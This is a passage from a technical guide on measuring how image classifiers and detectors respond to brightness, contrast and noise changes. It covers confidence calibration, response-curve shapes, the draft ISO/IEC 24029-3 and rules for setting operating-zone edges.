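That result is very regular, but a rank correlation doesn't measure how far confidence falls. A mean score that falls steadily from 0.90 to 0.89 over the whole range gets the same correlation as one that falls steadily to 0.20. Xu-Darme and colleagues chose ranks partly because they were comparing several confidence measures that might be calibrated differently. Their test also relates confidence to the strength of the darkening, not to accuracy, so the bias-free network would get a perfect 1.00 although its accuracy never changes.

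How closely the score tracks a perturbation also depends on the type of perturbation. The score tracked darkening closely, but when random noise was added to the images, the ResNet50's correlations were 0.05, −0.24 and −0.29, where −1 would have been ideal. This difference matters because a real camera in low light produces both darkening and noise.

### Overconfidence under distribution shift

Qadeer, Chau and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Trends in Out-of-Domain Confidence*, found that networks, with few exceptions, have lower confidence scores on data unlike their training data. However, the size of the drop is a poor guide to the loss of accuracy. One network sorted small photographs into ten classes with an accuracy of 94.8% and a mean confidence score of 0.982. The researchers gradually added noise to the photographs in one test and gradually faded them towards a uniform value in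 another, which is close to lowering the contrast. When the mean score had fallen to 0.845, the network was right on 51.6% of the faded images but only 10.6% of the noisy ones, which is about the rate of random guessing.

A network for handwritten digits did worse. Its mean confidence score approached 100% both when the images turned into pure noise and when they turned into a uniform frame, which is what extreme darkening or overexposure produces. Qadeer and colleagues got the same result with a range of uniform values.

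Li and colleagues measured the effect of a less artificial shift by applying a network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 to the larger photographs of STL-10. Accuracy fell from 93.2% to 47.1%, and the Brier score on STL-10 was 0.474. At that accuracy, a confidence of 0.471 for every image would have given a Brier score of about 0.249, and a confidence of 1 for every image would have given 0.529. The network's Brier score was therefore much closer to the value for complete confidence than to the value for confidence that matched its accuracy.

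They attribute such overconfidence to training that favours correct classification over accurate probabilities. The logit example helps explain why. A network that already classifies nearly all of its training images correctly can still reduce its log loss on them by making the logits larger, just as doubling them cut the loss on the runway image from 0.17 to 0.02. Larger logits increase the loss only on images the network gets wrong, and there are few of those until conditions change.

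### A 20% brightness change in mouth photographs

Abdian and colleagues tested a system that combines several networks. One of its tasks is to sort photographs of lips and tongues by whether they show a lesion suspicious for cancer. The labels record specialists' judgement, because biopsy results were not available for all the cases. The table gives the results for the 141 test photographs and the Brier score that a constant score would achieve at each accuracy.

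| Test images | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with a constant | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.7% | 0.031 | 0.041 | 0.115 |
| Brightness +20% | 87.9% | 0.127 | 0.107 | 0.415 |
| Contrast +20% | 83.6% | 0.091 | 0.137 | 0.300 |
| Random noise | 60.8% | 0.243 | 0.238 | 0.682 |

Abdian and colleagues give a formula that sums squared errors over the classes, but their values match an average over the classes. With two classes, this average equals the single-score formula that Li and colleagues use, so the comparison with a constant is fair.

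Brightening the images by a fifth lowered accuracy by about eight points and quadrupled the Brier score. Some of that increase reflects the extra mistakes, since the Brier score of a constant confidence also rose, from 0.041 to 0.107. The rest comes from the model's confidence scores, which had a better Brier score than the constant on the unaltered photographs but a worse one on the brightened photographs. Higher contrast reduced accuracy more, but the confidence scores remained informative. Contrast was therefore the more harmful perturbation when measured by accuracy, while brightness was more harmful when measured by Brier score or log loss.

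The evidence in the brightness row points to underconfidence rather than overconfidence. The Brier score has a 95% interval from 0.109 to 0.145, which is narrow for 141 images. If the increase in the score came mainly from very confident mistakes among the 17 or so wrong answers, the interval would be wider, because the score would depend heavily on how many such mistakes happened to be in the sample. Many correct answers with middling confidence scores would fit the narrow interval better. Abdian and colleagues trained the networks with label smoothing, which discourages confidence scores close to 1 and may have contributed. If the networks are underconfident, a system that acted only on high confidence scores would refer many photographs to a specialist unnecessarily.

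This test used only one brightened level, so it gives two points on a response curve and no information about darker images. In a separate test with 1,026 photographs of five dental conditions, the same change in brightness lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 91.5%.

### Does agreement between altered copies help?

A prediction may also be unreliable if a slight change to the image alters it. Kalita and Singh made six copies of each test image: one rotated by 2°, one with brightness multiplied by 1.1, and others with small changes to noise, contrast, sharpness and file compression. Their consistency score averages two quantities, the share of copies that keep the original class and 1 minus the mean change in the confidence score. The 10% increase in brightness changed between 0.9% and 3.7% of predictions, depending on the data set.

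AUROC measures how well each score separates correct predictions from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On unaltered images, across 16 combinations of network and data set, the plain softmax score reached 0.876 and the consistency score reached 0.819. The consistency score also took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

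Their explanation begins with the margin, the gap between the two highest logits. A perturbation can change the predicted class only if the margin is at most √2 times the distance by which the logits move. For the logits (3, 1, 0), the margin is 2, so they must move by at least 1.41 for the prediction to change. They can also move further without changing it, since halving all three moves them by 1.58 and leaves the prediction the same. Whether a prediction changes depends on both the movement and the margin, which can be calculated from the original output. Among images with similar margins, the size of the movement separated correct predictions from incorrect ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.515.

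Kalita and Singh applied the same inequality to a set of unlabelled images. They measured how far the logits moved and derived a margin above which a new image is very unlikely to change class under any of the six alterations. With the permitted risk set at 5%, this method certified 23.2% of unaltered images, and the share of images that were certified but still changed class did not exceed 0.3% in any run. On corrupted images, it withheld certification from more than 99% rather than certifying them wrongly.

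Agreement helped where the softmax score was badly misleading. Across 19 kinds of corruption at five severities, the consistency score was slightly worse than the softmax score, at 0.828 against 0.835, but on the four noise corruptions it beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. Under noise, mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.38 on average. A blurred copy was especially useful there because blurring removes some of the noise, and a prediction that changes as a result probably depended on that noise. For weather corruptions, which conventionally include brightness in this benchmark, agreement had no advantage over the margin.

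On noisy images, a method that combined agreement with confidence improved AUROC by 0.13 when Kalita and Singh fitted it on labelled images with the same corruption, but by only 0.009 when they fitted it on clean images alone.

Across five strengths of all six operators, the consistency score's AUROC fell from 0.903 at the mildest to 0.755 at the strongest, while the softmax score, which does not use the altered copies, stayed at 0.920. Strong alterations also change many correct predictions, so a change of class becomes a weaker sign that the original prediction was wrong.

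### Recalibration and the labels it needs

If the scores are wrong in a consistent way, an engineer can correct them without retraining the model. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number *T* before the softmax. The engineer chooses the *T* that gives the lowest log loss on a set of labelled images. A *T* above 1 lowers the scores, and the predicted classes never change.

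In the bias-free network, multiplying the pixels by *k* has the same effect as a temperature of 1/*k*. One temperature can therefore fully correct the scores at one brightness, but each brightness needs its own. A temperature that suits *k* = 1 leaves the network underconfident at *k* = 0.5 and overconfident at *k* = 2. Field data contain many brightness levels and other changes, so two images with the same score can have quite different chances of being classified correctly.

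Li and colleagues designed their method for this situation. It clusters unlabelled field images by the network's internal representation, and someone labels the image at the centre of each cluster. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then adjusts the score of each remaining image according to whether the network classified nearby labelled images correctly. It also selects the next image to label, favouring those whose adjusted score is uncertain and close to the threshold for action.

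On the STL-10 photographs, this lowered the Brier score from 0.474 to 0.101, compared with 0.387 for temperature scaling on the same 5,000 labelled images. On a task with cropped images, the score fell from 0.216 to 0.158, while temperature scaling gave no improvement. None of the six tasks varied brightness. Li and colleagues expect their method's advantage to vanish if the error is the same for every image, as when every camera view loses the same part of the frame. A uniform change in brightness may sometimes come close to this.

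All these methods need labels, because measuring calibration means comparing confidence scores with whether the predictions were correct. In a synthetic sweep the original labels carry over, so a tester can calculate the calibration error at every degree without labelling anything new. Field images cost more to label. Li and colleagues mention radiology, where finding the correct label may require a biopsy.

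The labelled sample must also have the right mix of classes. Kalita and Singh tested networks on retinal scans whose official test set has equal numbers of four classes, although one of them makes up only 8% of the training data. A ResNet-18 had a calibration error of 0.115 on this test set, against 0.009 on a balanced set of everyday photographs. The retinal task was also harder, but correcting for the mix of classes closed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and consistency.

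### The limits of an uncertainty estimate

Sicking and colleagues write that an accurate uncertainty estimator implicitly describes the domain in which a model functions properly. But tests show an estimator's accuracy only for certain data and conditions. Outside those conditions, its accuracy is as uncertain as the model's, so an engineer still needs a sweep to determine the operational design domain.

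One alternative measure tested by Xu-Darme and colleagues records the range of each artificial neuron's activation on the training images, then gives a new image a lower score the more neurons fall outside their range. Noise pushes neurons out of range, so the score fell as noise increased, with a correlation of −1.00 in every test. Darkening makes activations smaller, so fewer neurons exceed their limits and the score rose as the images got darker. The correlation with brightness was −1.00 for objects and cars, where it should have been positive.

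Another measure compares an image with patterns that recur in the training set. For the birds, the correlation between one version of this measure and brightness averaged 1.00 with VGG19 but −0.01 with ResNet50, where it varied widely between runs. The measure thus appeared to work with one network but not the other, although the two were almost equally accurate on the birds. An engineer therefore has to test the measure over the same range of brightness as the model, and test it again after replacing the network.

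### When confidence may stand in for accuracy

Mean confidence is safest as an estimate of accuracy between degrees that the tester has already checked with labels. If the calibration error is small at *k* = 0.6 and *k* = 0.8, and both scores and accuracy change smoothly, the mean confidence score at *k* = 0.7 is a reasonable estimate of accuracy there. Using it at *k* = 0.3 is much riskier, because a prediction can switch class and regain a high score in the dark, as in the example with biases. The estimate also applies only to the same model, a similar mix of classes and the same way of darkening the image, so a calibration check on clean, darkened photographs doesn't cover grainy ones taken at high gain.

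Kalita and Singh used the mean confidence score to estimate accuracy on corrupted images without labels, and the estimate was off by 9.1 percentage points on average. An alternative method sets a threshold on labelled clean images so that the share of scores above it equals the model's accuracy, then uses the share of new images above the same threshold as the estimate. This reduced the average error to 4.9 points. An error of 5 to 9 points may be tolerable for deciding which recordings to label first, but it is too large for locating a zone edge from confidence alone when the required accuracy is, say, 95%.

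Confidence is more dependable as a warning that something has changed. In the same experiments, an alarm based on the softmax score reached a balanced accuracy of 0.94 when its threshold was set on some corruptions and tested on others. An operator can use such an alarm to detect that the images no longer resemble the clean test set, but not to estimate how many predictions are now wrong. For the bias-free network, that number would be no higher than before.

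## The response curve and its shapes

Mean confidence can stay high while accuracy falls, so a tester with labeled data plots both against the degree of perturbation. Both curves should come from the same runs of the model.

### How a tester builds the curve

1. Fix the model. This covers its weights, the processing of images before they reach it, and the numerical precision of the hardware.
2. Fix a test set of *N* labelled images that played no part in training.
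3. Choose a brightness operator and the degrees *k*, including the nominal condition *k* = 1.
4. At each degree, alter every image, starting from the original file each time so that rounding and clipping do not build up.
5. Run the model on each altered image *i*. Record *z*ᵢ(*k*), which is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and the confidence score *c*ᵢ(*k*).
6. Average over the images to get the accuracy *A*(*k*) = (1/*N*) Σ *z*ᵢ(*k*) and the mean confidence *C*(*k*) = (1/*N*) Σ *c*ᵢ(*k*).
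7. Calculate an interval for each average and plot both curves with their intervals.

The tester should keep the individual records as well, because the averages do not show which images failed at which degree.

The 95% interval for an accuracy *A* measured on *N* images extends about 1.96√(*A*(1 − *A*)/*N*) to either side. At an accuracy of 0.95, that is 0.043 with 100 images, 0.014 with 1,000 and 0.004 with 10,000. Halving the interval takes four times as many images. The interval is wider when accuracy is near 0.5. At 0.52, it is ±0.031 with 1,000 images. For mean confidence, the standard deviation of the scores replaces √(*A*(1 − *A*)) and is usually smaller.

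When a model makes no errors, the formula gives an interval of zero width, even though a model with a true error rate of almost 3% would get 100 out of 100 images right one time in twenty. The formula also assumes independent images, and a thousand frames from ten drives contain much less information than a thousand separate scenes. When many frames come from the same drive, the tester can repeatedly draw whole drives at random with replacement, recalculate the curve each time and use the spread of the results as the error bar.

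### Using the same images at every degree

Suppose a model is right on 950 of 1,000 images at *k* = 1 and on 940 at *k* = 0.8. With a different set of images at each degree, the 0.010 drop in accuracy would have a 95% interval of ±0.020, so chance could easily explain it.

With the same images at both degrees, the tester can count the predictions that changed between right and wrong. Suppose *r* = 14 went from right to wrong and *w* = 4 from wrong to right. The other 982 images had the same result both times and add nothing to the difference. The standard error of the drop is √(*r* + *w* − (*r* − *w*)²/*N*)/*N*, which gives a drop of 0.010 ± 0.008 (95% interval). A drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the separate error bars at the two degrees still overlap, so a comparison by eye would miss it. Pairing helps less if darkening also corrects many errors. With 40 changes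 from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, the drop is still 0.010, but the interval widens to ±0.016.

The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 (2025), on statistical tests of neural networks, uses the term "minimal pair" for two data points that differ only in the property under test, such as a photograph and its darkened copy. Pairing makes comparisons between degrees of perturbation more precise, but it does not correct the height of the curve. If the test set contains too many difficult images, the measured accuracy will be too low at every degree.

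### Plateau, shoulder, slope and floor

The table describes an imaginary classifier tested on 1,000 images. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from an experiment.

| *k* | Accuracy | 95% interval | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.52 | ±0.031 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | ±0.026 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.91 | ±0.018 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | ±0.015 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
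| 1.0 | 0.95 | ±0.014 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| 1.2 | 0.94 | ±0.015 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| 1.4 | 0.92 | ±0.017 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| 1.6 | 0.84 | ±0.023 | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| 1.8 | 0.72 | ±0.028 | 0.85 | 0.13 |

The *plateau* runs from *k* = 0.8 to *k* = 1.2, where accuracy stays within 0.01 of its highest value. The curve has a *shoulder* at 0.6 and another at 1.4, where accuracy starts to fall faster. The *slopes* lie beyond the shoulders, where accuracy drops by 0.13 and then 0.26 per step on the dark side, and by 0.08 and then 0.12 on the bright side.

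A *floor* is a level of accuracy that further alteration doesn't change. The table stops before accuracy reaches one. At *k* = 0, every image is black, so the model assigns them all to the same class. Its accuracy is then the share of test images that belong to that class, or 0.10 if there are ten equally common classes. The floor on the bright side may be higher, because a colour value of 0 stays at 0 however large *k* becomes. At *k* = 255, every colour value is either 0 or 255, and some outlines may remain visible.

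This classifier is more sensitive to brightening than to darkening when pixel values are changed by the same ratio. Multiplying them by 1.8 gives an accuracy of 0.72, while dividing them by 1.8 (*k* ≈ 0.56) gives about 0.88, by interpolation. Accuracy is only 0.52 at *k* = 0.2, but that setting divides the pixel values by five, a much larger change than at *k* = 1.8.

The gap between confidence and accuracy widens as *k* moves away from 1 in either direction. At *k* = 1, a mean confidence of 0.96 corresponds to 40 expected errors in 1,000 inputs, and the classifier makes 50. At *k* = 0.2, mean confidence corresponds to 250 expected errors, and the classifier makes 480. Accuracy falls by 0.43 between these two values of *k*, while mean confidence falls by only 0.21. The expected calibration error at *k* = 0.2 is at least 0.23, the difference between mean confidence and accuracy.

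### Brightness curves from experiments

In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) altered 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, in ten ways at ten levels each. Five existing networks then classified the altered photographs without retraining. For brightness, Lohn shifted pixel values, which range from 0 to 255, by up to 220 in either direction. A shift of 220 turns every pixel with a value of 220 or less black when darkening, and every pixel with a value of 35 or more white when brightening.

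The networks' brightness curves differed in shape as well as height. VGG16 and VGG19, which have nearly the same design, were similarly stable. Inception did poorly on both brightened and darkened images, while Xception, which is based on Inception, behaved more like the unrelated ResNet-50. An engineer therefore can't assume that a related network will have the same curve.

Lohn used the gradual declines to argue that neural networks are less brittle than their reputation suggests. A brittle system works well within certain limits and breaks down just outside them. Lohn's description fits the averages, but the prediction for a single photograph is either right or wrong, so accuracy on that photograph can only change in sudden steps. The average over a thousand photographs looks smooth because the steps come at different degrees of alteration. A gentle slope therefore shows that the images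 differ in how much alteration the model tolerates, and a model that fails abruptly on every image can still produce such a slope.

A medical detector gave a similar curve in *A deep-learning-based framework for identifying and localizing multiple abnormalities and assessing cardiomegaly* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which varied the brightness of 6,000 chest X-rays in steps of 0.1 around a nominal 1.0. Small changes had little effect on the detector and large changes had a marked effect, so the curve was a plateau with slopes. The plateau's height depended on how much box overlap the scoring required. At nominal brightness, mean average precision was 0.629 with a required overlap of 0.5 and 0.769 with 0.1.

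Fan and colleagues note that X-rays with very poor brightness are rare in routine practice. The detector scored between 0.572 and 0.605 at the stricter overlap on X-rays from four other hospitals. These scores support their view that it works across ordinary variation in equipment, though the mix of abnormalities also differed between hospitals.

Chen and Chung retrained their network for every brightness factor *k* and give exact accuracies for 15 of them. Accuracy was 88.5% at *k* = 1 and stayed above 82% from 0.5 to 2.0, but fell to 64.6% at 0.05 and 54.2% at 3.5. They altered the training images instead of the test images, which reverses the direction of an ordinary sweep. A network trained at *k* = 0.05 learns from nearly black images and then has to classify ordinary ones that are twenty times brighter, so the left end of this curve is closer to a test of extreme brightening than of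 darkening.

Their curve is also uneven. Accuracy was lower at *k* = 1.5 (82.5%) than at 1.75 (84.3%), then dropped from 82.8% to 74.1% between 2.0 and 2.25. With 10,000 test images, sampling error is less than one percentage point at these accuracies, so it is unlikely to explain the dip at 1.5. Random variation between training runs, which doesn't affect the curve of one fixed model, may explain it.

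### A safe threshold based on first failures

In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) define a safe threshold from the point at which each image first fails. They raised the strength of a perturbation from 0 to 100% in steps of 2.5% and recorded, for each image, the lowest strength at which a detector's output changed. The output counted as changed if the class was different or the box no longer overlapped enough with the original one. The mean of these strengths over the test images is the average first failure coefficient.

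They tested four detectors on 100 images, 60 from dashboard cameras and 40 from a general collection. The table gives the coefficients, with standard deviations across images in brackets.

| Detector | Darkening | Brightening |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.988 (0.015) | 1.000 (0.000) |
| YOLOv11s | 0.905 (0.242) | 0.250 (0.287) |
| YOLOv5s | 0.886 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.315) |
| Detectron2 | 0.885 (0.275) | 0.165 (0.278) |

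The strengths are given on the scale of the software that altered the images, so 90% darkening does not necessarily mean *k* = 0.1. Three of the detectors failed at much lower strengths under brightening than under darkening. Clipping may have contributed, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Faster R-CNN did not fail on the same brightened images before full strength, so they must have kept enough detail for at least one detector.

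Pettersen and Zhu treat the coefficient as an operating limit. Faster R-CNN has a coefficient of 0.70 in fog, so they expect it to fail above 70% fog. But the coefficient is a mean, so it can be far above the strength at which the first images fail. If a detector first failed on 92 of 100 images at a strength of 0.975 and on the other 8 at 0.10, the mean would be 0.905 and the standard deviation 0.24, almost the same as YOLOv11s's results for darkening. A limit of 90% would then allow use at strengths from 10% to 90%, where the detector fails on 8% of images. Pettersen and Zhu suggest using the standard deviation alongside the mean, which would at least reveal this spread.

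The coefficient is directly related to the response curve. If every image that fails at one strength also fails at all higher strengths, the mean strength at first failure equals the area under the curve of the fraction of images that still pass. Pettersen and Zhu say it is unclear whether detectors fail this way. Curves with very different shapes can have the same area.

The comparison needs no labels, because the reference is the detector's own output on the unaltered image. Agreement is therefore 100% at a perturbation strength of zero, however accurate the detector is. If a detector labels a pedestrian as a post and still does so when the image is darkened, the image counts as a success.

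Mean confidence stayed high and almost flat up to 90–95% darkening, then fell rapidly to zero as the images approached complete blackness. Pettersen and Zhu conclude that the detectors can operate through the night, but that conclusion is too strong because darkened daytime photographs lack the sensor noise of real night-time images.

### What produces each shape

A wide plateau can come from varied training images, and developers can also widen it deliberately through *augmentation*. For example, each time the software uses an image in training, it might multiply the pixel values by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 and keep the label. Mistakes anywhere in that range then increase the training loss, so training adjusts the weights to reduce them.

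Pettersen and Zhu examined the effect of augmentation on detectors that find cones around a racetrack. The baseline detector had a brightening coefficient of 0.867, and all three versions trained further on altered images worked over the full brightening range. Results for darkening and rain improved by only two to five percentage points. The average over seven conditions rose from 83.9% to 89.6% in the first of these versions, then fell slightly with more training, and all three did worse than the baseline in snow. The first version was also trained on extra pictures of orange cones, so augmentation may not account for the whole improvement.

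The baseline was derived from YOLOv5s, which had a brightening coefficient of only 0.240 on the road images. The two models had much the same design, but their training and test images differed, and either difference could have changed the curve.

Training on altered images can reduce accuracy under ordinary conditions. When Chen and Chung altered the brightness of 4% of their training images, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. When they altered half of the images, it fell from 88.5% to between 78% and 82%, depending on the brightness factor. They applied one fixed factor to the altered images, so augmentation over a moderate range might reduce accuracy less.

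A plateau that comes from augmentation may be narrower in practice than in the test. If the tester alters the images with the same operation the developers used for augmentation, the test images will resemble the training images. Testing with a different operation, or with real photographs taken in different light, would be a stronger check.

A slope is steeper when more images fail at similar degrees. A set of photographs with the same pale background can produce a cliff, because the background clips in all of them at about the same *k*. The operator can also produce a cliff. In Pettersen and Zhu's snow test, every detector's confidence dropped sharply between 0 and 2.5% strength and then climbed again, and in rain it fell in steps at about 40% and 60%. They attribute these changes to the software that drew the weather, since all the detectors reacted at the same strengths.

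The choice of axis can also change a curve's shape. When Lohn covered part of each photograph with one square patch, accuracy fell slowly at first and then faster. The axis showed the patch's side length, and the covered area grows with the square of that length.

A curve can have a second peak, for example if the training set contains many dusk images but few between dusk and full daylight. The main peak may also lie away from *k* = 1. If the test images are darker than the training images, brightening them a little can raise accuracy. The tester can check for this by comparing the brightness of the two sets.

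The floor of a response curve can be well above chance when the strongest alteration leaves some useful information in the input. In Lohn's test of Gaussian blur, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line and then levelled off much higher than chance, probably because a blurred photograph keeps its colours and rough layout.

### What ISO/IEC 24029-3 asks for

ISO/IEC dated the draft 8 December 2025. BSI published an identical British edition, *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026), on 2 February. The Serbian standards institute lists the ISO/IEC project at stage 40.60, the close of voting on a draft, on 28 April 2026, so the text was not yet an international standard at that point.

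The draft requires developers to set thresholds before the assessment and to justify them in writing. This stops a tester from looking at the finished curve and then choosing a limit that the model meets. Developers must also identify the perturbations that the system should withstand, such as changes in lighting, and the draft recommends formally describing their type, variability and intensity.

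Two of the methods it describes suit a brightness sweep. One compares the model's performance in expected and unexpected conditions, and the model passes if the drop is smaller than a threshold. The other counts the share of individual test cases that fail. This second method can work without labels if the tester compares the model's outputs before and after changing the input, as Pettersen and Zhu did.

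A limit on the drop in accuracy alone would let a weak model pass. A classifier with an accuracy of 0.60 at every degree of perturbation has a drop of zero, so the draft would count it as robust. The application therefore also needs a minimum accuracy.

The draft requires testers to examine each perturbation separately where possible, and in meaningful combinations. A single brightness curve does not cover these combinations. Testers may divide the domain into regions if they can justify the division, but the model must then meet the threshold for each region. The draft also describes a bootstrap in which developers retrain the model on resampled data. This measures how much performance depends on the choice of training examples, so it cannot provide error bars for the response curve of one fixed model.

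## Reading zone edges from the curve

An engineer must choose a rule for finding zone edges on a response curve, and different rules can give very different edges. The table shows the edges that several rules give for the imaginary classifier from the previous section, which has an accuracy of 0.95 at *k* = 1 and results at nine degrees from 0.2 to 1.8.

| Rule | Dark edge | Bright edge |
|---|---|---|
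| Accuracy of at least 0.90 | 0.585 | 1.45 |
| Accuracy of at least 0.80 | 0.43 | 1.67 |
| At most 0.03 below the accuracy at *k* = 1 | 0.67 | 1.40 |
| Mean confidence of at least 0.90 | 0.51 | 1.63 |
| Accuracy of 0.50 | below 0.2 | above 1.8 |
| Steepest fall | between 0.2 and 0.4 | between 1.6 and 1.8 |
| Largest change in slope | 0.4 | 1.4 |

### A fixed required level

The simplest rule is to set a required level *L* and accept every degree of perturbation where accuracy is at least *L*. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) similarly requires that a model estimating a helicopter's weight from 14 flight parameters keep its average error below a threshold. No simple formula links the parameters to the weight, so the engineers cannot specify the right output for each input and instead limit the average error.

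The curve usually crosses *L* between two tested degrees. If accuracy is *A*₁ at the last passing degree *k*₁ and *A*₂ at the next degree *k*₂, a straight line between them puts the edge at

*k** = *k*₁ + (*k*₂ − *k*₁)(*A*₁ − *L*)/(*A*₁ − *A*₂)

For *L* = 0.90, the model in the imaginary curve passes at a brightness of 0.6, where its accuracy is 0.91, and fails at 0.4, where its accuracy is 0.78. Linear interpolation puts the dark edge at 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.01/0.13, or about 0.585, and the bright edge at 1.4 + 0.2 × 0.02/0.08 = 1.45. With a lower level of 0.80, the edges move out to 0.43 and 1.67. The engineer can call the two added bands, 0.43 to 0.585 and 1.45 to 1.67, the degraded zone.

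A straight line between measured points probably underestimates accuracy slightly here, because the curve gets steeper further out. Near a floor, where the curve flattens, a straight line would overestimate accuracy.

If the engineer uses mean confidence instead of accuracy, the same level of 0.90 gives a zone from 0.51 to 1.63. Accuracy is about 0.85 at the dark end of that zone and 0.82 at the bright end, because confidence exceeds accuracy by more as *k* moves further from 1. At the bright end, the classifier makes about 18 errors per 100 images, when the application allows 10.

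The level should also apply at each degree separately. Accuracy averages 0.907 over the six tested degrees from 0.4 to 1.4, so a tester who pooled them would pass the whole range, including *k* = 0.4, where accuracy is 0.78.

### A permitted loss from the nominal condition

A relative rule compares the score at each degree with the score at *k* = 1. If the permitted loss is 0.03, the imaginary classifier must reach 0.92, which gives a zone from *k* = 0.67 to *k* = 1.40.

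*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* uses a relative rule that permits no loss within the range of visual change that people tolerate, and requires 95% confidence that the model meets it. A model passes only if its estimated loss plus 1.645 standard deviations is 0 or less. ResNet50 failed the test for random noise because its estimated loss was 0.0045, less than half a percentage point, with a standard deviation of 0.0061, which gives a total of 0.0145.

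A model whose true loss was zero would pass this test only about one time in twenty, because it would have to score better on the noisy images by chance. ResNet50 would have passed if the permitted loss had been 0.02. The calculation also treats the two accuracies as independent, although they come from the same photographs. A paired comparison would usually give a smaller standard deviation.

A relative rule isolates the effect of brightness and suits comparisons between models, even without labels. But it can penalise an improvement. Suppose a new version of the imaginary classifier raises accuracy from 0.95 to 0.98 at *k* = 1 and from 0.91 to 0.92 at *k* = 0.6. The accuracy loss between the two grows from 0.04 to 0.06, so with a permitted loss of 0.05, *k* = 0.6 would drop out of the zone.

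The fixed level is the better choice for an operating limit because the harm from a wrong answer does not depend on how well the model performs in good light. A relative rule is still useful as a warning, since a large drop in performance inside the acceptable zone can show that the model depends on lighting more than its developers intended.

### The 50% point from psychophysics

Psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli, has long used such curves. Experimenters vary a stimulus, plot how often an observer answers correctly, and read off a threshold. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) applied the method to neural networks. They showed people and three networks photographs from 16 categories and gradually lowered the contrast or added noise. They estimated the level at which each reached 50% accuracy by drawing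 a straight line between the two nearest tested levels.

At a noise width of 0.1, accuracy fell from 89.9% to 44.0% for VGG-16, from 81.7% to 34.0% for GoogLeNet and from 70.0% to 19.3% for AlexNet, so all three networks crossed 50% at a width below 0.1. Human accuracy fell only from 80.5% to 75.1% at that width, and was still 45.6% at 0.35.

The 50% level suits such a comparison because it lies on the steep part of the curve, far from both perfect accuracy and chance, which was 6.25% with 16 categories. The choice of level is a convention that depends on the task. *Perception of saccadic reaction time* used a 75% threshold for a task in which observers chose between two answers, where guessing alone would give 50%.

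The 50% point would be a poor operating limit for most applications, because the model is wrong half the time there. It also represents a drop in accuracy of 20 percentage points for AlexNet but 40 for VGG-16. The imaginary classifier never reaches it within the tested range.

### Steepest falls and sharpest bends

An engineer without a required accuracy level may want to put the edge where the curve seems to change. The steepest fall is a poor choice because a large share of the images may already have failed before it. On the dark side of the imaginary curve, the steepest fall lies between *k* = 0.4 and *k* = 0.2, where accuracy drops from 0.78 to 0.52.

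The sharpest bend, often called a knee or elbow, looks more promising because it marks the end of the plateau, but elbow points have no established definition, according to *On a Notion of Outliers Based on Ratios of Order Statistics* (2022). Most methods use the point of greatest curvature, which depends on how the axes are scaled. The table gives the slope of each dark-side segment on two brightness scales, *k* and its natural logarithm.

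| From *k* to *k* | Drop in accuracy | Slope per unit of *k* | Slope per unit of log *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 to 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 to 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 to 0.2 | 0.26 | 1.30 | 0.38 |

On the ordinary scale, the slope changes most at *k* = 0.4, from 0.65 to 1.30. On the logarithmic scale, it changes most at *k* = 0.6, from 0.10 to 0.32. The bend moves from an accuracy of 0.78 to 0.91, although the measurements are the same.

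A threshold crossing barely moves between the two scales, because the same degrees have an accuracy of at least 0.90 on both. Its interpolated position shifts only from 0.585 to 0.582, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other.

*Spectral information criterion for automatic elbow detection* (2023) describes a method that finds the same elbow when an axis is shifted or multiplied by a constant, so brightness can be in percent or fractions. Taking the logarithm of an axis can still change the result, because it stretches some parts of the axis more than others.

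*Deep Learning Approach for Knee Point Detection on Noisy Data* (2024) describes another method, Kneedle, which smooths the curve, rescales both axes to run from 0 to 1, and finds the point furthest from a straight line. Without smoothing, this puts the dark-side bend of the imaginary curve at *k* = 0.6. If the tester then adds a result for completely black images, with an accuracy of 0.10 for ten equally common classes, the bend moves to *k* = 0.4. The new point changes the range of both axes, which shifts every other point.

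*Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (Schubert, 2022) reports the same weakness in methods for choosing the number of clusters in a data set. For data with three overlapping clusters, Kneedle chose three when the plot went up to 10 clusters and five when it went up to 25. Kneedle also found an elbow, at four or five clusters, in uniform data that had no clusters.

When error grows in a straight line, the curve has no bend to mark an edge, so the edge depends on how much error the application allows. *Lost in Fog* (2026) reports an example from tests of Alpamayo R1, a model that plans a car's path from camera images. The average path error was 2.00 metres on unaltered images and grew by about 0.05 metres for every 10 units of added noise. A straight line fitted the results well, though the tests covered only four noise levels. If an application allowed an error of 2.2 metres, a line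 starting at 2.00 would reach that limit at a noise level of about 42.

A bend in the curve can still help the tester decide where to add more degrees. It cannot replace a requirement, because its position does not show how many errors the application can accept.

### Where the required level comes from

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives a required performance level from an aircraft's safety objectives. In the paper's example, a neural network detects "No Entry" signs in each camera image, and the system warns pilots when their taxiing aircraft approaches one.

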